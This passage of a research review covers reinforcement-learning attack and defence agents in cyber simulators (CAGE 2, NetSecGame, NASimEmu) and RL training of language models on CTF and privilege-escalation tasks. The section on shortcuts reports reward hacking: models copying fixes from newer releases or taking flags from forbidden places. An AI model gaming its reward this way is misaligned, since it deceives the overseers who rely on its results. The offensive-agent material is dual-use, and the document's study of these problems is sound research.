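Much of the later work uses CAGE 2, a public competition scenario that runs in the CybORG simulator. Its network has 13 machines in three subnets. The user subnet has five office computers, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has a critical server and three other machines. The defender's observation is 52 bits, four for each machine. The defender can wait, monitor, analyse a machine, remove malicious software, restore a machine to a clean state, or place a decoy. Counting every choice of target and decoy type, there are 145 possible actions.

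In CAGE 2, the red agent starts on an office computer and must get through the enterprise subnet to disrupt the critical server. The two main scripts are "B-line", which starts with part of the network layout and takes the shortest route, and "Meander", which takes over each subnet completely before moving to the next. Neither steals anything, so CAGE 2 provides only indirect evidence about espionage.

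### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

CAGE 2 has a dense reward, meaning the agent gets feedback at nearly every step for many conditions and actions. According to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), the defender loses points every turn for each machine on which the attacker has full privileges, with larger losses for more important machines. The defender also loses points for restoring a machine, because this interrupts the people using it.

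Dense rewards speed up learning, but they assign relative values to outcomes that are hard to compare. Suppose the defender loses 0.1 points for each step an intruder spends on an office computer and 1 point for restoring the computer. With fewer than ten steps left in the episode, the defender scores higher by leaving the intruder alone.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense rewards for training defenders with sparse ones, which give feedback only in a few conditions. Their simplest sparse reward gives 1 point for every step in which the attacker controls no machine. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and network. In Yawning Titan, a very abstract simulator, the attacker controlled an average of 2.7 machines against defenders trained on this reward and 6.2 against those trained on a typical dense one. A sparse reward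 that only penalised the loss of the entire network did worst, with an average of 10.3. As a defender improves, it hardly ever receives that penalty and so has little to learn from.

In CAGE 2 the averages were much closer, at 1.29 machines for the sparse reward and 1.41 for the standard one, but the defenders behaved very differently:

| Average per episode | Standard reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
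| Times the attacker gained full privileges in the enterprise subnet | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Times it gained them in the operational subnet | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Times it disrupted the critical server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward protected the critical server almost perfectly but repeatedly let the attacker take over other machines. That may be tolerable if the only danger is disruption, but it would be a serious failure against a spy, who might find everything they wanted on an enterprise server.

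Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default, but their CAGE 2 results are mixed. Disruptions of the critical server were rare, but about nine times as common with the sparse reward as with the standard one. In the worst 5% of cases, the attacker controlled an average of 3.11 machines with the sparse reward, compared with 2.02 with the standard reward.

They also found that when an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, neither the simulator's reward nor the defender's next observation shows the takeover. This omission is important for espionage because a short period of access may be enough to copy a file. The order of moves also affected how many machines the attacker held. In Yawning Titan, with a reward that combined a bonus for a clean network and a penalty for a lost one, the average was 0.9 machines when the attacker always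 moved first and 4.5 when the order was random.

A language model can also write the rewards. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write rewards for an "aggressive" attacker, which does as much damage as it can quickly, and a "stealthy" one, which tries to keep its foothold for a long time. For the final, damaging action, which can represent encrypting or exfiltrating data, the model set an immediate value of 150 for the aggressive attacker and 15 for the stealthy one, with a recurring value of 50 for both. It also wrote rewards for two "proactive" defenders, which lose points for doing nothing. The first earns points for placing decoys, while the second receives a small penalty for each one.

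The red agent followed the same script throughout and never learned from these rewards. They affected only the blue agent, which received them as penalties when the attacker hit real machines and as bonuses when it hit decoys. The team measured how many steps passed before the attacker's first damaging action. In 95% of episodes, the delay was longer than:

| Attacker reward used in training | Baseline defender | First proactive defender | Second proactive defender |
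|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The experiment can't support Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that a defender should switch strategy according to the type of attacker it faces, because all three rows involve the same attacker behaviour. The differences are also uncertain, since each figure comes from 50 episodes and so depends on the two or three worst. The results do suggest that a language model can write rewards that produce a working defender, sometimes a better one than the experts' rewards produced.

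### How scripted attackers flatter defenders

A defender trained and tested against the same scripted attacker may have learned to handle only that attacker. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and found that 23 did nothing to deal with changing conditions, most often on the assumption that other participants, such as the attacker, would always behave the same way. They demonstrated the problem in a faster version of CAGE 2, where a perfect score is 0. A defender trained against B-line scored −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander.

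Better designs may reduce this loss. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) describes a defender that scored −20.8 against Meander after training only on B-line, although the two experiments may not be directly comparable. The defender's developers tested it only on the attackers supplied with CAGE 2 because, they write, designing a red agent is difficult.

A modest change to a scripted attacker can sharply lower a defender's score. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) studied a later competition scenario with a team of defenders and another scripted attacker. They kept the attacker's list of actions but changed how often it chose each one, so that it spent more time doing damage. The score of KEEP, a leading defender, fell from −187 to −1,116, and its main rival's score fell from −136 to −843. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses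 a defender trained with RL, so an attacker that beats one of these agents has not beaten a defence it would meet in practice.

The most direct test is to train an attacker against a strong defender. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, did this in CAGE 2 with KEEP and with the defender that won the competition. They trained some attackers on the scenario's own reward and others on a reward for progress through the stages of an attack. They also tried adding new attack actions that neither defender had met in training. Success is the share of steps in which the attacker disrupts the critical server:

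| Attacker | Against the competition winner | Against KEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Either script | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the scenario's reward | 0.03 | 0 |
| Trained on the staged reward | 0.66 | 0 |
| Trained on the staged reward, with new actions | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.43 to 0.71 |

The competition winner had a perfect record against the scripts, yet a trained attacker could disrupt the server about two thirds of the time without any new actions. The attacker trained on the scenario's own reward almost entirely missed this weakness. A trained attacker's low success rate may therefore reflect only poor training, which could also explain the near-zero win rate in the zero-sum study.

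KEEP's results are more encouraging for defenders. No attacker beat it in the original scenario, although the team trained only four attackers of each type and reported the best. The new actions let some attackers break its defence, but retraining KEEP against those attackers reduced their success to between 0 and 0.08 and made its scores against the scripts only slightly worse. However, Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained KEEP on the same attackers and did not report training a new attacker against it, so the improvement might not hold against one.

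### Letting both sides keep learning

Self-play continues these rounds by training each side against an opponent that is also improving. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for finding faults in a new simulator but recommend that red and blue agents eventually develop together. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) added a trainable defender to Microsoft's simulator and allowed both sides to train jointly. Outside network security, *GPT-Red* (2026), on a language model trained to attack other language models, found that self-play produced sturdier defenders and that training only the attacker made it effective mainly against the opponent it had trained on.

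*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) adapts a more systematic method, double oracle, to network defence. The attacker and defender each keep a collection of strategies and use a mixture of them. Each side learns the best response it can find to the other's mixture and adds it to its collection. With exact best responses, this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Deep RL finds only approximate best responses in large networks, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the defender never learns to stop a strong attack that training misses.

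Newer simulators also give the defender a more realistic view. In *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), for instance, the network has 15 to 30 active machines, and three defending agents read simulated Windows logs that mix signs of an attack with ordinary activity. Actions take time, so isolating a machine can interrupt an attack in progress. In one of the five scenarios, espionage, the attacker tries to keep its access and steal data. The simulator can record how much data leaves the network.

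The published results again depend heavily on the attacker. Against a simple scripted defender, an attacker that skipped reconnaissance never took over a machine, and the network's services stayed up 100% of the time. Against the same defender, a better attack script, which scanned before attacking, took over 2.3 machines on average and reduced service uptime to 90.4%.

The main training result comes from a ransomware scenario in a simplified version of the simulator, which replaces the logs with a single alert value for each machine. The defenders' average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.71. Jankowski has not checked the simulation against a real network and leaves full training in all five scenarios to future work, so the espionage scenario does not yet have a result for a fully trained spy facing a fully trained defender.

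## Experiments that move a trained agent to another network

Most of the attacking agents described so far were tested in the same network where they were trained. A real intruder can rarely practice in the target network, so how well an agent transfers to a new network matters more than a high score in a familiar one.

Small differences between the training and test environments can make an agent perform worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent trained to attack a virtual machine with one known weakness on a configuration that had the same weakness but differed in other ways, such as its open ports and operating system. The agent did much worse. They call the difference between the training and real environments the reality gap, and the resulting loss of performance the generalisation gap.

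### A network with new addresses

Ondřej and colleagues tested how agents handle a change of network addresses, probably the smallest change an attacker could meet. Every machine on a network has a numerical address, and organisations routinely reassign these. The team made six versions of one NetSecGame network that differed only in their addresses, trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth.

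The network has five office computers, five servers and an outside server that receives the stolen data. A firewall lets the office computers reach only three of the servers, but nobody defends the network. The agent starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to get into the server subnet, find the server that holds the data, take control of it and send the data out. It earns 100 points for the theft, loses 1 point per step and loses 10 points for failing.

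The numbers of states and actions quoted earlier for NetSecGame come from this network. Each of the 11 machines can be unknown, known or controlled, and another 42 features (13 services, five data items, four networks and 20 possible firewall blocks) can each take two values. This gives 3¹¹ × 2⁴², or about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ states. With N machines, M networks, S services and D data items, the number of possible actions is

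NM + 2N² + NS + N²D = 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1,034.

The last term is the number of ways to send data, since the agent has to choose an item, a source and a destination. Most of those transfers would only move data within the organisation. An agent that picked at random from the actions available at each step still won 6% of episodes.

### What the agents were given

The DQN agents receive 12 numbers for every available action, such as how many services the target runs and what share of the known machines the agent controls. None of the numbers is an address. One of the two versions keeps a separate store of successful experiences so that it can learn from them more often.

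The double deep Q-network (DDQN), the deep RL version of double Q-learning, takes as input a text description of everything the agent has discovered, including the addresses. A pretrained language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture the text's meaning. The agent also knows the full list of possible actions in advance. Because success is rare, the team gave it extra reward whenever an action changed the state. By the published formula, a step that discovers something earns 4.9 points and the theft about 15, so three such steps earn nearly as much as the theft.

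The conceptual agent replaces addresses with descriptions, such as "a controlled machine with this port open", and learns a table of values by Q-learning. When the agent chooses an action, a translator picks a real machine that fits the description, usually at random if several fit. Handwritten rules also remove pointless options, such as stealing the same data twice.

Two agents use meta-learning, which trains a policy to be a good starting point for further learning. For each training layout i, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) first adapts the policy's weights θ to that layout, then changes the starting weights so that the adapted versions do better:

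θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Lᵢ is the loss on layout i, which falls as the agent earns more reward, and α and β set the size of the two changes. Reptile, which needs less computation, moves the starting weights towards the adapted ones. Both agents use much the same 12 numbers as the DQN agents. Only these two were allowed to learn in the new layout, and they practised there for 150 episodes before the scored test.

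The last two agents use language models. ReAct prompts gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to analyse the situation and then choose an action. The prompt contains the rules, examples of valid actions and the results of the last ten actions. LLM-BERT keeps the analysis step but uses smaller models to choose the action, which the team trained on records of ReAct playing the five familiar layouts.

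### Which agents could still steal the data

The win rates, in percent, were:

| Agent | Input includes addresses | Familiar layouts | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | No | not given | 6.0 |
| DQN, one store | No | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| DQN, two stores | No | 35.4 | 2.5 or 3.1 |
| DDQN | Yes | 100 or 0 | 0 |
| Conceptual | No | 95 in four of five runs | 65.5 |
| MAML | No | 35 to 42 | 40.0 |
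| Reptile | No | unstable | 2.8 |
| LLM-BERT | Yes | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| ReAct | Yes | varied | 95.1 |

Where the table gives two figures joined by "or", the paper contradicts itself. For the DDQN, the contradiction changes what the result means. The results section reports a 100% win rate in all five training layouts, which would make the fall to zero a complete failure of transfer. But the later analysis of the agent's behaviour gives its win rate on a familiar layout as zero, which would mean it had not learned to win even there.

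Ondřej and colleagues attribute the DDQN's failure mainly to the embedding. They embedded states from the same network under four address ranges and found four clearly separate clusters, so the agent received very different inputs for situations that were equivalent for an attacker. This is a plausible cause if the agent had learned the task in the first place.

The DQN results are hard to explain in the same way, because the DQN's 12 numbers contain no addresses, so a network in which only the addresses have changed should look familiar. The two columns also describe different agents. Those in the "familiar" column were trained and tested on a single layout, while those in the "new" column were trained on five. According to the behavioural analysis, the one-store DQN also did worse than random play on a familiar layout, and won about as often there as on the new one. Perhaps training on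 five layouts went badly, or the policy needed random exploration to escape dead ends. It won 37% of episodes during training, when it took some random actions, but the final test allowed none.

These problems weaken the paper's conclusion that agents fail because they depend on particular addresses. Only the DDQN is a clear example of this, and its score on familiar layouts is in doubt. ReAct and LLM-BERT are both given addresses, yet neither had trouble with the new ones.

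The conceptual agent did best among those that learned the game by trial and error. It needed about 331,000 training episodes, compared with 5,000 for each DQN agent, and a person had to decide which features of a machine to keep. Its drop from 95% to 65.5% may be exaggerated, because training stopped as soon as a run reached 95% in an evaluation, and that score could have been partly luck.

The conceptual agent's average score also seems overstated. The comparison gives it 62.0 points, close to ReAct's 63.9, but it was trained on its own reward scale, with 1,000 points for success. The 62.0 appears to be its average on that scale, 620.8, divided by ten. On the common scale, a win after 50 steps is worth about 50 points and a timeout about −100, so the agent's win rate of 65.5% would give an average close to zero.

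MAML showed no clear loss of performance, but its 150 practice episodes could involve up to 15,000 actions inside the target network. A real intruder would be unlikely to take that many actions unnoticed, and could not reset the network after each episode. The paper gives no win rate for MAML before it adapted, so we don't know how much the practice helped. Reptile had the same opportunity to practise and still did worse than random play.

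ReAct won 250 of 263 episodes, taking an average of 28 steps to win. It had no training on any of the six layouts, so its result reflects pretraining rather than the transfer of skills learned in the game. Its win rate had a spread of 22 percentage points, which is about the standard deviation of any series of wins and losses with a 95% success rate. The team suggests that this spread is a sign of instability, but the uncertainty in the average win rate is only a little over one point.

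### Getting stuck

The failing agents rarely reached the stage of trying to steal data. In the new layout, the one-store DQN kept looking for services, and the DDQN continued early reconnaissance until close to the time limit. An agent with a fixed policy can easily get stuck this way because, when an action reveals nothing new, the agent's input stays the same and it chooses the same action again.

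The language-model agents usually had a sensible plan but could also get into loops. In 12 of its 13 losses, ReAct used up its allowance of invalid actions. LLM-BERT repeated itself much more in the episodes it lost, which lasted 88 steps on average. On a real network with working alarms, such repetition might expose the agent, but this experiment could not measure that.

Ondřej and colleagues warn that their agents differ in computing power, prior knowledge and permissions, so the ranking does not show the effect of any one technique. They also tested only one new set of addresses. A machine moving to another subnet, a changed firewall or a larger organisation would be a harder test.

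### From one simulator to another

Saika and colleagues made a larger change by moving agents between simulators. They trained an agent in one called CyberWheel and wrote a translator that describes machines and actions in terms of common attack stages. In a second simulator, NetSecGame, with a limit of 25 steps, the agent won 13.5% of episodes without the translator and 47.4% with it, compared with 0.2% for random play.

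They then added an encoder, a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. This made no real difference in NetSecGame, where the win rate was 45.2%. In CyberBattleSim, whose observations are much less similar to CyberWheel's, the agent won none of 20 episodes with the translator alone and all 20 after the encoder was added.

According to the paper, the encoder reduced the agent's loss of performance between CyberWheel and NetSecGame by 70%, from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. But the loss shrank because the agent did worse in CyberWheel, where its win rate was 60.5% with the encoder and 99.1% without it. Its performance in NetSecGame did not improve.

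Another approach is to vary the training networks so much that memorising one becomes useless. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt NASim to run on graphics processors, which made it up to 80 times as fast, and generated many different networks with up to 40 machines. For networks with many connections between subnets, choosing training examples on which the agent still had much to learn worked better than choosing them at random. Agents trained on sparsely connected networks also did well on denser ones. The team's explanation is that sparse networks provide a natural progression from easy to hard, since some of their subnets are unreachable and the task is effectively smaller.

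This may be a more practical way to get general attack skills than describing every machine's role by hand. However, Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out detection, defenders and exfiltration. Their agents win by gaining the required privileges on sensitive machines, so the results cover reaching the data but not getting it out.

### A simulator built from recordings

The simulator that Li and colleagues built from recordings of an emulated network belongs to CyGIL, a Canadian defence research project. They estimate the probability that action a changes observation o to o′ by counting:

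P(o′ | o, a) = (times a led from o to o′) / (times the agent took a after observing o)

If an action worked in seven of ten recorded attempts under the same conditions, the simulator makes it work 70% of the time. Once the recordings exist, training takes minutes instead of days. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) used about 157,000 recorded actions for a network of nine machines in four subnets.

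A simulator built from recordings of ten days of random actions was not good enough to teach an agent the best attack, but one built from recordings of a complete DQN or PPO training session in the emulator was. This means an agent had already found its way through the network before the simulator could teach another agent to do so. Even when the team alternated between the simulator and the emulator, the useful steps had to come from the emulator.

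When an agent tries something the recordings don't cover, the simulator usually assumes that nothing happens. This is a reasonable guess, because most actions an attacker can take fail in most situations, but it means the simulator contains only routes that can be pieced together from the recordings.

Li and colleagues report "full transferability" because an agent trained in the simulator carried out the best attack in all 50 test runs in the emulator. However, the emulator contained the same network that had produced the recordings, with the same machines, starting point and goal. The result shows that the recordings were accurate enough to train on, which is useful for comparing algorithms quickly, but not that the agent could attack a second network, or even the first one after someone had changed its addresses.

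### A planted file on real machines

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) tested transfer both to new layouts in simulation and to running machines. The framework combines a modified NASim with an emulator that accepts the same actions. A translator turns each action into commands for an existing attack toolkit and converts the results into the format the agent takes as input.

The first test compared two neural networks, with six training runs of each. One had a fixed number of inputs and separate weights for each position in the list of machines, so anything it learned about the third machine did not apply to the fourth. The other used the same weights for every machine and could handle any number of them. It had 4,684 parameters, compared with 77,294 for the fixed-input model. The two did about equally well on the layouts they were trained on. On layouts with a different structure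 and size, the shared-weight model did better, both when moved from small computer networks to medium ones and when moved from medium to small.

The test on running machines was much smaller. The team put a trained agent into an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine, and followed it for 17 steps. The agent took over the entry machine, tried one subnet, found nothing valuable there and moved to another. It then gained full privileges on a machine with sensitive data and recovered a planted file.

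This is the closest any trained agent in this section came to stealing data from running software, but it is a single demonstration with no success rate. The emulated network was a variation on a layout from training. Every sensitive machine in those layouts ran a particular database service, which gave the agent a strong hint about where to look. Some ordinary machines ran the service too, but an agent could learn to look for it without knowing anything about the data.

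Some connections and attacks failed for no obvious reason, which did not happen in the simulator. The agent recovered by repeating the action. Janisch and colleagues explain that a failed action leaves the agent's observation unchanged, so the agent usually chooses the same action again. This helped here, but it can also trap an agent in a loop.

### When the simulator and the test share a design

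The successful transfer shows that the simulator's actions correspond to things a real toolkit can do. Janisch and colleagues also conclude that their simulator is realistic, but they built the emulated machines to match it, with six services, five of which the agent could exploit. The simulator assumes that an attack works whenever the right service is present, while a real organisation may have fixed the weakness or configured the service differently. The framework also leaves out stolen passwords, firewalls that block only some kinds of traffic, and a defender. Because the emulator leaves out the same things as the simulator, the experiment cannot show how much they matter.

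A stricter test uses a network built for another purpose, or at least includes activity that the simulator lacks. Nyberg and colleagues came closer to this by training defending agents in a simulator and then testing them against an automated attacker on a Swedish cyber range. They trained one RL agent with perfect alerts and another with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. On the range, the false-alert rate for each type of attack step averaged 1.7% without simulated users and 3.3% with them.

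The team measured the total cost of the attack and of the defender's own disruption, so a lower number is better. The attacker either took a direct route or explored more widely:

| Defender | Direct, no users | Direct, with users | Exploring, with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| RL, trained with false alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Simple rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
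| RL, trained with perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

When the attacker took the direct route, ordinary activity roughly doubled the cost for the rule and for the agent trained with perfect alerts. Both shut down or isolated too many healthy machines. Training with some false alerts helped, but against the direct attack that agent still did worse than having no defence. The people did far better than any automated defender, but there were only five of them.

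These results show that a policy can learn its task in simulation, operate on real machines and still make poor decisions because the simulation lacked ordinary users. Checking only whether its commands worked would not have revealed this problem. The agents are defenders, so we cannot use the results to estimate how much worse an attacker would do.

Saika and colleagues offer even weaker evidence for transfer to an emulator. They compared how often the transferred agents and an agent native to the emulator used each type of action. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was about 0.09 for the transferred agents and 0.11 for the original. But two agents can use the same mix of actions in a different order or against different machines, and only one may succeed. The paper gives no win rate in the emulator and describes direct emulation as an open challenge.

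### What simulators leave out

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments met online to discuss how to build better training environments for defending agents. Hicks and colleagues wrote the resulting guidelines, in which the virtualisation gap means inaccuracies in the virtual network and the modelling gap means inaccuracies in the learning problem built on it. CyGIL and NASimEmu run real software, which mainly narrows the virtualisation gap, but their agents still choose from a short list of prepared actions.

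The guidelines are about defence, but most of the omissions they describe also affect simulated theft:

| What simulators often omit or simplify | What this means for theft |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | There is no normal traffic to hide in and there are no false alarms to distract the defender |
| Opponents that adapt | The same route out keeps working |
| Actions that take different amounts of time | Sending a large database can take as long as a scan |
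| Events that happen at the same time | Nobody can interrupt a transfer halfway |
| Long periods of activity | The agent never has to keep its access for months |
| Realistic observations | The agent may learn at once that a machine holds valuable data |
| Detailed actions | One command can stand for collecting, packing and sending the data |

On the Swedish range, the direct attack did more damage against two of the three automated defenders when users were added, possibly because the attacker had more time while the defenders responded to false alerts. A simulator without users may therefore underestimate an attacker in some networks and overestimate it in others.

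Leaving out time and traffic matters most for espionage, where the attacker may need to return repeatedly without attracting attention. Hicks and colleagues recommend actions of varying length, overlapping events, and training without fixed episodes where the real problem has no natural end. They consider modeling time an open challenge.

For the study of data theft, the most serious omission is probably realistic data. In NetSecGame and NASimEmu, as in the simulators described earlier, the designers have already decided what is worth stealing. Hicks and colleagues criticise "magic" observations, which give an agent information it could not get from real tools. A label that identifies the valuable file is a good example. Without the label, the network would need realistic documents, most of them worthless to a spy. An agent that receives only 12 numbers about each possible action could not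 tell those documents apart, but a language model could at least read them.

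## Experiments that train language models on security tasks by reinforcement learning

ReAct did well in NetSecGame without training on the game. Other researchers have used RL to train language models on security tasks, so we can ask what RL adds to a model that already knows a lot about software.

Experiments that train language models on security tasks by reinforcement learning (RL) are fairly rare. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reports that only eight of more than 160 papers on security agents used RL or preference learning, a related method that trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. It credits the figure to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The survey's current version covers 274 papers, so the count probably comes from an earlier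 version and is out of date. The survey also includes work on attacking and protecting AI agents, and many of those papers would have had no reason to train a model.

Shaikh and colleagues don't train the language model either. The model sets goals, and a small policy trained with PPO picks each action in CAGE 4, the competition scenario with a team of defenders. They report that language models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters could not sustain a multi-stage attack there on their own. ReAct had an easier task, because nobody defends the network in NetSecGame.

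### A reward that a program can check

Unlike the small agents, which choose from a fixed list of actions, a language model writes its own commands or code, so its possible actions are practically unlimited. Trial and error can still work because pretraining has already made sensible commands likely, whereas starting from random text would be hopeless.

The reward usually comes from a checker, a program that confirms the result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the checker returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits capture the flag (CTF) security contests, in which players prove they have broken into something by recovering a secret string, the "flag".

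Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, used a similar check for privilege escalation, which means gaining full administrator rights from an ordinary account. Each attempt runs on a fresh machine with a new random secret in a file that only the administrator can read. The model succeeds by reading the secret, which it can't guess or remember from an earlier attempt.

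Some tasks are harder to check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training a model to produce an input that triggers a particular known software bug. A crash doesn't prove that the input triggered the right bug, because a complex program can crash in dozens of ways. One existing checker accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. According to Xiaomi, this method rejects correct answers when the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the versions can also affect the result. Xiaomi's checker compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report.

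None of the rewards in these studies depends on whether the model stays unnoticed or picks documents worth stealing. A program can easily confirm that a model has recovered a planted string, but it would be much harder to write one that checks whether the model has chosen a file worth stealing.

### Scoring each attempt against its group

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a similar method. Defensive studies use it too. *Minerva* (2026), for example, trains models to analyse information about cyber threats.

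GRPO is the method, introduced earlier, that replaces the critic with a comparison among several attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because the model samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. The checker then scores every attempt. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a paper on attacks against shared GRPO training, gives the formula for the advantage of attempt i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

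Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training ignores text that came from the machine, because the model did not write it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to recover a flag and two succeed. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

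| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so Xiaomi drops these groups from training.

A rare success has a large effect on the model, but when the success rate is low, most groups of attempts contain no success. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups will, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. Many projects therefore begin with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples of successful work. Normann and colleagues did this so that their model would solve a reasonable share of tasks before RL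 began.

Another remedy is to give partial credit, but this can reward the wrong behavior. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, gave 1 point for the correct flag and up to 0.8 for a well-formed answer and working code. When no attempt in a group finds the flag, those with the best-formed answers and working code still score above average. On hard challenges, the models learned to collect partial credit and stopped trying to find the solution, so the team trained only on easy ones.

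### When a shortcut earns the reward

The advantage depends only on the score. If one of the two successful attempts in the example solved the challenge and the other copied the flag from a place it was forbidden to look, both get +1.73. Training then makes every token in the second attempt more likely, including those that led the model to look there. Reward hacking of this kind is one possible explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face.

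*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than other kinds, but that reward hacking can still occur when training does little to keep the model close to its starting point. Xiaomi observed many cases of reward hacking on coding tasks. When asked to fix an old version of a program, the model sometimes downloaded a newer release and copied the fix from it, which passed the tests and earned the full reward.

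Xiaomi responded by removing leaked answers, cutting off network access and using another agent to search the training environments for remaining loopholes. That agent kept finding new ones through several rounds of repairs. During training on coding tasks, a grader also examined the attempts and set the reward to zero for any that it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. This happens before the group's average is calculated, so the example would have one success in eight, with the honest solution getting +2.65 and the copied one −0.38.

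Confirmed shortcuts occurred in less than 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. The true share may be higher, since this figure excludes any that the grader missed.

A reward can also encourage poor tactics that break no rule. Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, each consisting of one response from the model and the execution of its commands. Models trained with the bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before seeing any evidence that they would work. On new machines, the success rate of one of these models fell from 90% to 75% as training continued, while its success rate on the training machines stayed high. Models trained without the bonus also got worse with long training, but ended about eight percentage points higher. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so the size of the bonus's effect is uncertain.

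### How much the scores rose

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, used RL in two stages. In the first, the model read more than 500 expert accounts of practice break-ins and earned points for predicting the expert's next command. In the second, it worked on live CTF challenges. Normann and colleagues and Xiaomi both put supervised training before RL, while Muzsai and colleagues used RL alone. The scores, in percent, were:

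| Study and base model | Test | Before | Supervised training | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Cryptography challenges, solved at least once in 8 attempts | 10 or 35 | – | 88 |
| Kong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AutoPenBench, 33 break-in tasks, solved at least once in 3 attempts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 24.2 |
| The same model | Cybench, 40 CTF tasks, solved at least once in 3 attempts | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
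| Normann and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 12 privilege-escalation tasks, 10 runs each | 40.8 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Xiaomi, Qwen3.5-9B | Triggering known bugs, average of 3 attempts | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

In the rows for Kong and colleagues, supervised training is an alternative tested for comparison, not a step towards the final model.

The models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and all of them improved. But some of the gains look less solid as task counts than as percentages. Pentest-R1 went from solving one task to eight on AutoPenBench, and from three to six on Cybench. With either RL stage alone, the model solved three AutoPenBench tasks. Kong and colleagues conclude that the two stages reinforce each other. This is plausible, but they tested only one model per training setup, and the conclusion rests on a difference of five tasks.

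The paper's introduction gives a rise in the cryptography score from 0.35 to 0.88, but its tables start from 0.10. The tables appear to compare different tests, because the 0.10 covers all 50 test challenges and the scores after training cover only the easy ones. The 0.35 may be the base model's score on the easy challenges, which would make it the fairer starting point.

Solving a challenge once in eight attempts is also a lenient standard. The trained model solved only 24% of the challenges in at least five of eight attempts. During training, the share of attempts in which the model found the flag rose from about 10% to 30%.

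Normann and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, with 120 test runs per model and careful checks that nothing specific to the test had appeared in training. Their figure of 93.3% replaces an earlier 95.8%, which *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) still quotes. Every test machine had a weakness, so the experiment can't show whether the model would recognise a secure machine and stop.

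In both studies that used supervised training and RL in sequence, supervised training improved the model more. Normann and colleagues' model gained 38 points from supervised training and 14 from RL, while Xiaomi's gained 26 and 16. Both studies used training examples from a stronger model. Xiaomi took its examples from its larger MiMo models, so some of what the small model learned by imitation may originally have come from RL.

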